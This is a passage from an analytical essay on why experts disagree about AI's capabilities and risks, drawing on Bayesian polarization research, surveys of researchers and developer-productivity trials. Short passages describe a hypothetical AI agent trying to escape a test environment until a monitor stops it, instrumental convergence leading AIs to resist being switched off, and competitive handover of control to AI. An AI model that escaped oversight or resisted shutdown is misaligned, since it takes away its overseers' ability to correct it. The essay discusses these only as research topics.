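Such cases can arise without carefully chosen probabilities. When Jern and colleagues set the probabilities at random in problems whose structure allowed divergence, ideal reasoners diverged in 5% to 12% of trials.

The additional disagreement can be as broad as a worldview. In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about the same breakdown, which had ended safely. The supporters became more convinced that nuclear power was safe and the opponents more convinced that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns even in a safe industry, so the new information for them was that this one was contained, while the opponents thought a safe industry wouldn't have breakdowns. AI incidents could divide experts in the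 same way. Suppose an AI agent tries to escape from a test environment and a monitor stops it. An expert who expected such attempts but doubted the monitor should feel reassured, while one who trusted the monitor but thought the agent would never try should become more worried.

It is less clear whether people reason like this. Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a version of the disease problem. Among those reminded that the two tests couldn't both be right, 43% became more certain when that was the correct response, compared with 22% in a control group whose certainty should not have changed. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain, which was wrong. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 Americans and again found more people becoming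 more certain when they should (45%, against 31% in the control group). But the average change in certainty was no larger than in the control group, so participants polarized less than ideal reasoners would have. They behaved most like someone who can keep only two hypotheses in mind at once. These results modestly support the theory, but the researchers gave participants all the numbers, which AI experts have to come up with themselves.

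### Selective scrutiny

Experts also choose which evidence to examine closely. The philosopher Kelly defends some of this behaviour in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, but not that of a dogmatist who ignores evidence against her belief because she reasons that, since the belief is true, the evidence must be misleading. If two equally reliable authorities contradicted each other, she would side with whichever she heard first. Kelly thinks it is clearly unreasonable for a conclusion to depend on the order of the evidence in this way.

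But people in polarization experiments usually spend more time on unwelcome evidence rather than ignoring it. They look for flaws and other explanations, and they often find real ones. A programmer who checks only unwelcome benchmark results for leaked answers may well find a real leak. She then knows of a rival explanation that her colleagues don't, and how far a result supports a theory depends on which rival explanations one knows about. Kelly points out that scientists work in much the same way, putting most of their effort into results that the accepted theory can't explain.

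His defence covers only people who don't realise they are doing it. Once the programmer learns that she has been checking one side's results more closely, she should conclude that the flaws she has found are a skewed sample, and become less confident. AI researchers can hardly claim to be unaware of this problem, since many of them deal with skewed samples in their work.

People can often foresee how their opinions will change, and the earlier theories don't explain how this could be rational. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that it can be. A student choosing between a laboratory that builds AI products and one that studies AI catastrophe can probably guess how each would change her views. Standard Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow such predictable changes. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she thinks she might rationally hold later, because if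 she expects good evidence to persuade her, she should already be persuaded.

Dorst answers that some evidence is clear when it points one way but ambiguous when it points the other. He illustrates this with word puzzles in which some letters are missing and the player has to judge whether any word fits. Suppose that a word fits half of the puzzles, and that the player finds it in half of those. When she finds it, she is certain. When she doesn't, the chance that she missed one is a third. If her confidence always dropped to exactly a third after a failed search, it would still average 50% across all the puzzles, as the standard theory requires. But a string of letters can look more or less like a word, and she can't be sure how much weight to give that impression. In Dorst's model, the right confidence after a failed search is two thirds if there was a word and one third if there wasn't.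 Her average confidence is then 58%, even though every search can be expected to make her more accurate.

Over many puzzles, she will predictably become convinced that more than half had a word. Suppose coin tosses decided which puzzles had words, with heads meaning a word for her and tails meaning a word for another player. She would come to think that most of the coins had landed heads, and the other player would come to think that most had landed tails. Dorst tested this on people and found that the two groups' opinions diverged by 7 to 23 points more with ambiguous puzzles than with clear evidence.

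Looking for flaws in a study is a similar search. An expert who finds a flaw knows what to think, but one who finds none may have missed something. Someone who has spent years among capability skeptics will be good at spotting flaws in impressive results, while someone from the AI safety community will be good at spotting gaps in reassuring ones. If each looks where they are most likely to find something, their views will move further apart.

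Dorst's strongest result assumes that the player forgets the details of each puzzle and remembers only her conclusion. He accepts that someone choosing a policy for life would do better to examine both sides equally. The reasoning he defends can be justified at each step but leads away from the truth in the long run. Begby similarly argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that polarization need not show that any individual is irrational, even if the echo chambers it helps to create are bad for everyone collectively.

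### Why conversation need not bring agreement

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. If two people started with the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two haven't shown each other their evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

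For example, suppose two researchers both start at 50% and then each privately see a different piece of evidence. The first researcher's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises their estimate to 80%, while the second's has a ratio of one half, which lowers theirs to 33%. When they share their estimates, each can work back from the known starting point to the strength of the other's evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both researchers should settle on odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

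This fails without the common prior. An expert who hears that a colleague puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% can't tell whether the colleague has strong evidence against it or just started with a low prior. Even if the skeptic and the concerned expert in the table shared everything they knew, their odds would still differ by a factor of about 200, as they did at the start.

The other conditions fail too. Dorst notes that it must be common knowledge between the two people that both have been rational, but AI experts openly suspect each other of bias. They also don't know each other's exact probabilities, and some may not have any. A researcher who writes "5%" because a survey asked for a number may never have thought of extinction as having a probability, and might write "1%" next month.

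### Bias or a reasonable discount

The best-known evidence of bias in judging research comes from a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Participants thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. Supporters' and opponents' ratings differed by about 2.5 points on a 17-point scale. After reading both studies, both sides reported more confidence in their original views.

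Lord, Ross and Lepper objected that participants used the evidence they still trusted to strengthen the same belief that had led them to discount the rest. They did not object to participants trusting a study less because it contradicted what they had good reason to believe, as most scientists would do with a study reporting a herbal cure for cancer. Jern and colleagues reply that even strengthening the belief can be rational. For example, someone might be 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. If the experts were right, a study finding deterrence would be rare, so the existence of one suggests that they are wrong. In a model built on these assumptions, seeing one study on each side raises her confidence in deterrence from 80% to 88%. An expert concerned about AI who believes that most of the industry wrongly dismisses the danger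 could argue similarly. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the 1979 participants thought this way, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

A recent experiment on AI has the same problem. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked students at a Chinese university to rate the logical argument in two passages about children's critical thinking. A Baidu chatbot had written one passage and a student the other. Nobody told the participants which was which, but in a first group of 129, about nine in ten guessed correctly. In a second study, 233 students answered 23 questions about AI writing. Their opinion of AI's logic predicted how they rated one passage relative to the other, but their opinion of its style and creativity didn't. Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceptions distort people's judgement of machine reasoning.

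The data don't establish that the students' attitudes toward AI biased their ratings of the passages. In the first study the students rated the passages before giving their views on AI, and the second used a similar questionnaire, so a student who had just found the AI passage weak may have thought less of AI as a result. It is also unclear whether the link is positive or negative. Cun and colleagues report that people who thought better of AI's logic rated the AI passage more favourably, but their published averages, as labelled, show the opposite. The AI had also invented its research references, so a student who distrusted AI and discounted them would have been right. The students who preferred the AI passage believed the references were real.

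In a 2020 paper, *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand explain why experiments of this general kind often fail to identify a motive. Researchers can randomly assign a participant to see evidence for or against her side, but evidence against her side is usually both unwelcome and surprising. She might rate it harshly because she dislikes the conclusion or because she had reason to doubt it. Random assignment varies both factors together, so it can't show which one caused the rating.

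To separate the effect of motive from that of information, an experimenter has to give people a motive at random while leaving their information the same. Gelpí and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which 1,206 people tried to work out the cause of a problem in their home state, such as an acidic lake. Some read that one of the possible answers would raise their own taxes by 5%. This threat made the problem feel more personal, but it had no significant effect on how people revised their beliefs after seeing test results. A hypothetical tax rise is a weaker motive than a career, so the result doesn't show that AI experts are unbiased.

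A version for engineers could use an unfamiliar coding tool that nobody has an opinion about yet. The researchers would give every engineer the same facts about the tool and ask how likely a good trial result would be if it worked and if it didn't. Then they would randomly choose half of the engineers and offer them a paid role that would exist only if the tool failed. If those engineers rated a good result as weaker evidence than the others did, different priors couldn't be the reason.

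### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the best-developed worldview on the less alarmed side. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Invention can go very fast while hospitals and courts still change only as quickly as training, regulation and trust allow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. They think the danger depends more on a system's power than on its intelligence, and that people can limit that power through restricted access, audits and ways to shut the system down.

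Narayanan and Kapoor openly present their view of AI as a worldview. They say that a worldview's assumptions, vocabulary, methods and interpretations of evidence support one another, so people with opposed worldviews can look at the same facts and both feel confirmed. One of their examples is the speed of adoption. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, which many people saw as extraordinarily fast. Narayanan and Kapoor looked instead at how much people used it, which was between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and concluded that adoption was not especially fast. Anyone who expects AI to spread like earlier technologies will find the figure for hours more informative, and that figure will then strengthen their expectation.

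Kapoor, Narayanan and the researcher Rishi Bommasani have since published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which sets out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A brilliant proof is therefore only weak evidence against their view, while an AI that ran a hospital well for years without supervision would be strong evidence.

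Many concerned experts start from a different comparison. Stuart Russell has likened humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks describes how AI could displace humans. A company that lets AI act without waiting for human approval can undercut one that waits, and armies face similar pressure. Each handover of control makes sense to whoever makes it, but after many of them, the most influential systems are those that were best at gaining influence, whether or not they serve human interests. On this argument, the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on put those who adopt them at a disadvantage, so competition tends to eliminate them.

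Both sides can cite history. Electricity never took control from the people who used it, but more capable species and states have often displaced less capable ones. Which precedent applies to AI depends on whether it remains a tool or becomes an agent with its own aims, and counting past cases can't settle that.

Much current evidence can't settle the disagreement either. Suppose a company lets AI write nearly all its code and has engineers review the results. Narayanan and Kapoor would see the move into supervision that they predicted, while Hendrycks could see an early stage of the handover he predicted. If both worldviews made this arrangement about equally likely, its likelihood ratio is near 1 and neither side should change its view. Learning whether companies that review less take customers from those that review more, or whether accidents, insurers and courts force the companies that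 cut review to restore it, would be more informative.

### When "different priors" becomes an excuse

Any belief follows from some prior, so people can use this account to excuse almost any belief. Priors can also be motivated. A programmer who wants his skills to keep their value might settle on a 0.1% chance that AI will replace him, and then respond to every new model exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Identity-protective cognition would have shaped his prior before he saw any evidence.

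Gelpí and colleagues found a hint of this. Among people threatened with the tax rise, those who thought the problem affected them more held slightly firmer opinions before seeing any test results. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the pattern could easily be due to chance. The same people also later moved toward the answer that would cost them money, which wishful thinking wouldn't explain.

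The best reply to the objection is that a person's priors have to be consistent with their other beliefs. A risk skeptic may say that she gives little weight to long theoretical arguments about unprecedented events because people can construct persuasive ones even for false conclusions. That is reasonable, but it should also make her doubt theoretical arguments that AI will end poverty. If she distrusts only arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe, her principle doesn't explain her skepticism.

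A worldview also acquires a track record. Suppose three independent developments each had a 10% probability under one worldview and a 50% probability under a rival, and all three happened. Each was five times more likely under the rival, so together they favour the rival by 125 to 1. Someone who began with a strong preference for the first worldview could still hold it, but not with the same confidence.

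Some patterns of belief would count directly against sound reasoning. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. The equivalent in AI is an expert who becomes surer that AI is overrated when a model fails a test, and also when it passes, on the grounds that the test must have been bad. No prior can justify becoming surer whichever way the test goes. The suspicious engineer, by contrast, moved from 20% to 28% when the model passed, but on her own assumptions a failure would have lowered her estimate to 11%.

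Researchers could also test this view by giving experts the same studies in random order, along with the known criticisms of each, so that everyone sees the same objections. Sound reasoners with the same prior should reach the same conclusion whatever order they read the studies in. If the first study people read consistently had the most influence, their starting assumptions would not explain that effect.

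The strongest evidence against this view would be experts who said before a test that a good result would multiply their odds by ten and a bad one would divide them by ten, but then applied the full factor only if they got the result they had hoped for. Unless they had learned something new about the test, they would be breaking their own rule, whatever their priors were.

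## The view that experts disagree because they have read and tried different things

Two experts with the same starting assumptions and nothing at stake can still disagree if one has seen evidence that the other hasn't. If this is the main cause of the dispute over AI, the dispute should shrink as people read the same arguments and use the same tools. Skeptics and adopters also wouldn't be equally expert, because someone who has missed the relevant evidence knows less about the question, however good her general training.

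### The case for unequal exposure

A researcher can build excellent models without ever learning why some colleagues expect a catastrophe. One of their main reasons is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An AI designed to cure a disease and an AI designed to make money would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that, even though neither is hostile to people. A researcher who knows the danger only from films in which machines come to hate humanity may reasonably dismiss that story without having considered instrumental convergence.

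Experts also try different tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models that METR assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An engineer who gave up on an older model and a colleague who uses the latest one could both describe their experience accurately and still disagree about what AI can do.

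Even people who try the same tool may use it for different work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their codebase well saw little or no measurable gain. A senior skeptic and a junior adopter could therefore both be right about their own work, and wrong only if they generalise from it.

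Some evidence isn't public. In 2026 a team from METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust a conclusion they can't check. Even access to that evidence wouldn't guarantee agreement, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

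### Familiarity with AI safety ideas

The best evidence on what experts know about AI risk comes from Field, who emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which supported his work.

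Field asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The safety ideas included instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways for people to keep checking AI systems that become more capable than people), and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

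| Idea | Subject | Academics | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 63% | 58% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 44% | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 30% | 33% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 0% | 2% |
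| Machine-learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

These figures support the view that many experts haven't studied the case for concern. They are weaker evidence of who has thought about it, because people can know an idea without knowing its name. Many people in the field routinely do empirical risk minimization, which means training a model to make as few errors as possible on a set of examples, yet 43% of Field's respondents had at most heard of the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least one respondent in seven therefore accepted something close to its conclusion without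 knowing the term.

Field found two clusters of belief. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tended to expect advanced AI to try to preserve itself and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. This second group also wanted AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety.

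The link between knowledge and opinion is weak, however. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", but the correlation was only −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. With 111 respondents, the margin of error puts the correlation between about −0.40 and −0.05, so the true relationship could be anywhere from negligible to moderately strong.

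Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The difference makes sense, because people can switch off a misbehaving system in time only if they notice the misbehaviour, and scalable oversight is about how hard that may become. But only about 26 respondents knew the idea that well, so the 15% is four people.

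Safety researchers may also account for much of the gap. Field's percentages imply that the sample included at most about ten of them, and the averages he reports for them are possible only if there were seven. None of the seven can have agreed with the statement about the off switch, because their average answer was too low. If all seven knew scalable oversight, as seems likely, then about four of the other 19 people who knew it (21%) agreed with the statement. The gap between 21% and 41% could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

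Field suggests that some skepticism about AI safety comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. But the correlation between knowing the arguments and believing them fits the reverse explanation equally well. People who worry about AI read more about it, and some apply for AI safety fellowships, where they learn the vocabulary. People who find the first article unconvincing have little reason to read a second. Similarly, people who know the most astrological terms are probably more inclined than average to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean astronomers are skeptical because they haven't read enough about it. The arguments about AI may be far better than those for astrology, but the correlation can't show whether they are.

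### The reading test

Field's experiment with four randomly assigned texts avoids this problem. If lack of exposure were the main obstacle, the three warnings should have raised concern more than the magazine article did. Respondents were slightly more concerned on average after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They responded similarly to strongly contrasting texts, though they found Stuart Russell's the most convincing.

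Field takes the lack of movement as a sign that the two perspectives are robust and that people may be defensive about them, but the test was too weak to establish this. Only 87 people got past the reading to the last third of the survey, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The reading also took under five minutes, so the result is little guide to the effect of longer study.

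Some readers had also met similar arguments before. One objected that the text extrapolated from past growth, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did when he predicted human-level AI from the number of transistors on a chip, and added that many essays had already criticised such reasoning. Yann LeCun, too, almost certainly knows the arguments that persuaded Hinton and Bengio. Differences in exposure also don't easily explain why people on opposite sides of a structured debate came to understand each other's arguments and still disagreed, or why forecasts on an expert panel differed little between professions whose members presumably read different things.

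None of the four texts argued that the danger is exaggerated, so the experiment couldn't show whether concerned experts are the ones who have read too little, for instance about how slowly organisations adopt new technology. A fairer version would assign some people a course on AI safety and others an equally long course on the case against alarm. If unequal exposure explains the dispute, each course should most change the views of the people who knew least about its subject.

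### Developers in the same job

*Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) is the closest thing to a test of whether people with the same expertise reach different conclusions about AI's capability. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 54 developers, in 27 pairs, at a large multinational software company. Both members of a pair had the same manager, job title, seniority, country and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot, the company's approved AI coding tool, much more than the other. In the company's logs for April and May 2025, frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and infrequent users on 5.5.

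The researchers interviewed the infrequent user first, then asked the teammate how they had dealt with the same obstacles. Everyone had run into trouble with the tool, but they responded differently. One infrequent user had let Copilot change about 15 files, got compile errors, and went back to the "slow and methodic way". A teammate who had also struggled with prompts stopped writing them like web searches and began to explain the task, what they had already tried and where it had failed.

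Frequent users more often spoke of the tool as a colleague whose work they would have to correct. They tried it on unusual tasks, such as turning a sketch from a drawing program into web page code. Infrequent users more often treated it as a search engine or a better autocomplete, and expected either little from it or near perfection.

These interviews partly support the exposure view. Many developers said that management expected faster work because they had AI, which left them no time for the practice they needed to work faster with it. But pressure from a shared manager doesn't explain why two people on the same team formed such different views of AI. Miller and colleagues think the difference came mostly from how each developer saw the tool and reacted when it failed. On that account attitude comes first, and someone who expects little of the tool gives up early, learns little, and then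 has first-hand experience of it not working.

The paired developers may not have had equal expertise. Sharing a job title and grade shows that an employer values two people similarly, but nobody tested their skill. The infrequent user in a pair might be the better programmer, who needs less help, or the worse one, who can't tell good suggestions from bad. The logs also counted only Copilot use, so someone who used a rival tool all day would appear as an infrequent user. The patterns described for the two groups overlap too. Miller and colleagues quote the same developer as an example of both the cautious infrequent users who tried only what others had recommended and the frequent users who taught themselves from blog posts and videos.

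The developers' conclusions may not have differed much, either. To illustrate infrequent users' worries, the researchers quote one person who thought AI would take entry-level jobs because Copilot could now turn a written request into a finished code change by itself. Someone who believes that isn't skeptical about what AI can do. The study gives good evidence that people in the same job can have very different habits, but the researchers didn't set out to measure what those people think AI can do.

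### Reasons for not using AI

People who don't use AI mostly give reasons other than unfamiliarity. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 researchers who program as part of their work, nearly all at American universities. Of those who had never tried AI coding tools or had given up on them, 210 explained why in their own words. About a fifth said they wanted to do the programming themselves to learn it, and just as many raised ethical objections, often about the environment. Slightly fewer said that they didn't need the tools (42), that the tools didn't save time (41) or that the results were unreliable (40).

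Only 19 said they didn't know the tools well enough, and nine said learning them would take too long, which together make up at most 13% of the group. Lack of exposure may matter more than that, because a scientist who tried a chatbot once and got buggy code would be counted under "unreliable". At the time of the survey, in summer 2025, 64% of the scientists who used AI relied mainly on ChatGPT, and very few used agents that can edit and run code. More experience might change the mind of a scientist who found AI unreliable. It wouldn't address an objection to AI's energy use or a wish to learn to program without AI.

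*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries. About 20% of them, or roughly 40 people, didn't use AI. The main reasons they gave for not using it were that they lacked the skill or time, saw no need for it, or thought the tools were immature. The exposure view therefore fits some of them better than it fits the scientists.

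O'Brien and colleagues also found that scientists with fewer years of programming experience used AI slightly more often and felt slightly more productive with it. Both correlations are weak, at −0.12 and −0.14, so they explain no more than 2% of the variation. The best predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of AI-written code a person usually accepted at once. Novices may gain more because they have more room to improve, or they may feel productive because they check less. A survey of feelings can't distinguish the two. Adopters are not always novices, since users of specialised coding tools had a median of nine years' programming experience, compared with six for users of general chatbots.

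### When experience misleads

Adopters often tell skeptics to try the tools for themselves. That is good advice only if people can tell from trying a tool whether it helps them, and a randomized trial by METR gives reason to doubt that they can.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they had already contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks they needed to do anyway and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic models that were then among the best.

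The developers predicted that AI would cut their time on 246 tasks by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. Some said the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, so they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

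Experts in other fields predicted the result less accurately than the developers did. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. Experience with the tools also made no clear difference to the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and nobody seemed to improve much over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

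Becker and colleagues at first found one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and he seemed to work faster with AI. This suggested that AI helps developers once they have had enough practice. After publication, a second developer told them he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down. Including his tasks reduced the estimated speed-up for highly experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero, though two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

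Users can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which developers did a single, self-contained programming task. Those who used Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. But overestimates may be more common. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that studies of perceived effects gave more positive results than studies with objective measures.

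Knowing about this research may change how people judge their own experience. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR's researchers lean toward the explanation that their colleagues gave more accurate estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, but they acknowledge that the colleagues may be overcorrecting or doing different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may be unusual. Still, the results suggest that more exposure could move an expert's opinion of AI either way, depending on whether the exposure is to the tools or to research about them.

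### METR's follow-up and the current evidence

The 2025 trial tested tools that developers have since replaced. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the original developers' time by an estimated 18%, with a margin of error from 38% less time to 9% more. It cut the new developers' time by an estimated 4%, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both margins include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

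The bigger problem was that the experiment missed many of the cases in which developers expected AI to help most, so its estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

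It is hard to say how much AI speeds developers up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Experiments inside companies also disagree. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites some that found no significant change in the number of code changes developers completed and one that found a significant increase.

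METR's newer pilot, which compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, avoids the problem of refusals because everyone gets some AI, but this also means it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Its result suggests that newer models help more than older ones, so skeptics who still cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's tools are relying on old evidence. Adopters who cite only how much faster they feel have a different problem, because that kind of evidence misled all the groups METR asked in 2025.

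### Separating exposure, expertise and attitude

Whether skeptics and adopters are equally expert depends partly on whether skill with AI counts as expertise. If it does, heavy users have an advantage almost by definition, and the two groups are not equally expert. If it doesn't, the two groups may well be equally expert among people like Miller's developers, though only a test of their programming could show it. The same question arises about AI safety theory in disagreements over risk. A concerned expert may think that nobody can judge the danger without knowing that theory, while a risk skeptic may think that years of building real systems matter more, so each may define expertise in a way that favors their own side.

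The exposure view can also become an excuse for dismissing disagreement. However much a skeptic has read or tried, someone can still tell her that she hasn't read the right essay or used the latest model. To keep the claim testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how much reading or practice is enough, and accept that anyone who still disagrees after doing that much does so for another reason.

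Most of these studies can't separate the effects of exposure from those of prior attitudes, because people chose their own exposure. Random assignment solves this in principle, and a recent trial shows that it can be done over months instead of minutes. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave 400 social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents two months of free access to its own agent, Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The scientists with access started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post more papers. They were also more likely than the control group to use AI to analyse data (42% vs. 35%) and to check whether their results were robust (39% vs. 28%).

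Access is a mild form of exposure, since it raised these uses by 7 and 11 percentage points. Attitude still affected who took up the offer. Researchers can deal with this by comparing everyone who got access with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it, because random assignment gives both groups much the same mix of attitudes at the start. Suppose access raises regular use by 10 percentage points and raises the average probability people give to some claim about AI by one percentage point. If the offer affects opinions only through use, the people who became users because of it must have moved by about 10 points on average (1 ÷ 0.10).

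The researchers could test everyone's programming skill beforehand to see whether skilled people change their minds less than others. They could also time some of the work to find out whether people's new views were more accurate or only more enthusiastic. Recruitment would be the hardest part, because the keenest adopters wouldn't agree to work without AI, as METR discovered, and people who refuse to use it on ethical grounds wouldn't accept a free subscription. The trial would therefore mostly enrol people between the two extremes.

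## Whether opposed experts disagree about facts, forecasts or values

What people disagree about is a clue to why they disagree. If two experts differ because they have read and tried different things, at least one should be unaware of some established fact, such as what current models can do. If they reason soundly from different assumptions, they may agree about the present but disagree about causes or about what will happen next. If group loyalty divides them, one might expect them to want different things or care about different harms.

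### Taking an argument apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series, between April 2018 and March 2026. They treat an opinion as a conclusion that rests on five types of premise.

| Type of premise | What it states | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Every technological revolution has eliminated some jobs and created others |
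| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | Automation widens gaps in wealth |
| Definitional | What a term covers | True connection means being deeply seen and understood |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Replacing human contact with AI in dating is undesirable |

Language models did the extraction. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude each summarised what a guest said about AI's risks and effects, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked both summaries against the transcript and merged them. DeepSeek and Claude then each listed the guest's conclusions, the premises behind them and the links between the two, and GPT-4.1 made the final selection.

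The models also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had left unsaid. For example, Roman Yampolskiy said that guaranteeing AI safety would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. This comparison suggests that the task is hopeless only if nobody has ever managed anything similar, so the models added the implicit premise that nobody has.

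The process yielded 1,943 conclusions. Within each topic, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and had the models judge whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that contradicted each other. Koçak and colleagues call each contradiction a divergence, and a root if it doesn't depend on any other. Suppose one guest says that AI will improve slowly, so engineers will have time to fix its flaws, and another says that it will improve suddenly and leave them no time. The guests disagree about speed and about fixing flaws, but settling the first disagreement would settle the second, so only the disagreement about speed is a root.

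### Three debates compared

Guests use some types of premise more than others, so raw counts of roots would be misleading. Factual premises made up 38.6% of the premises in the arguments about existential risk, so about the same share of roots would be factual if disagreements fell on premises at random. The table gives the actual share of roots for each type, with the share expected at random in brackets.

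| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
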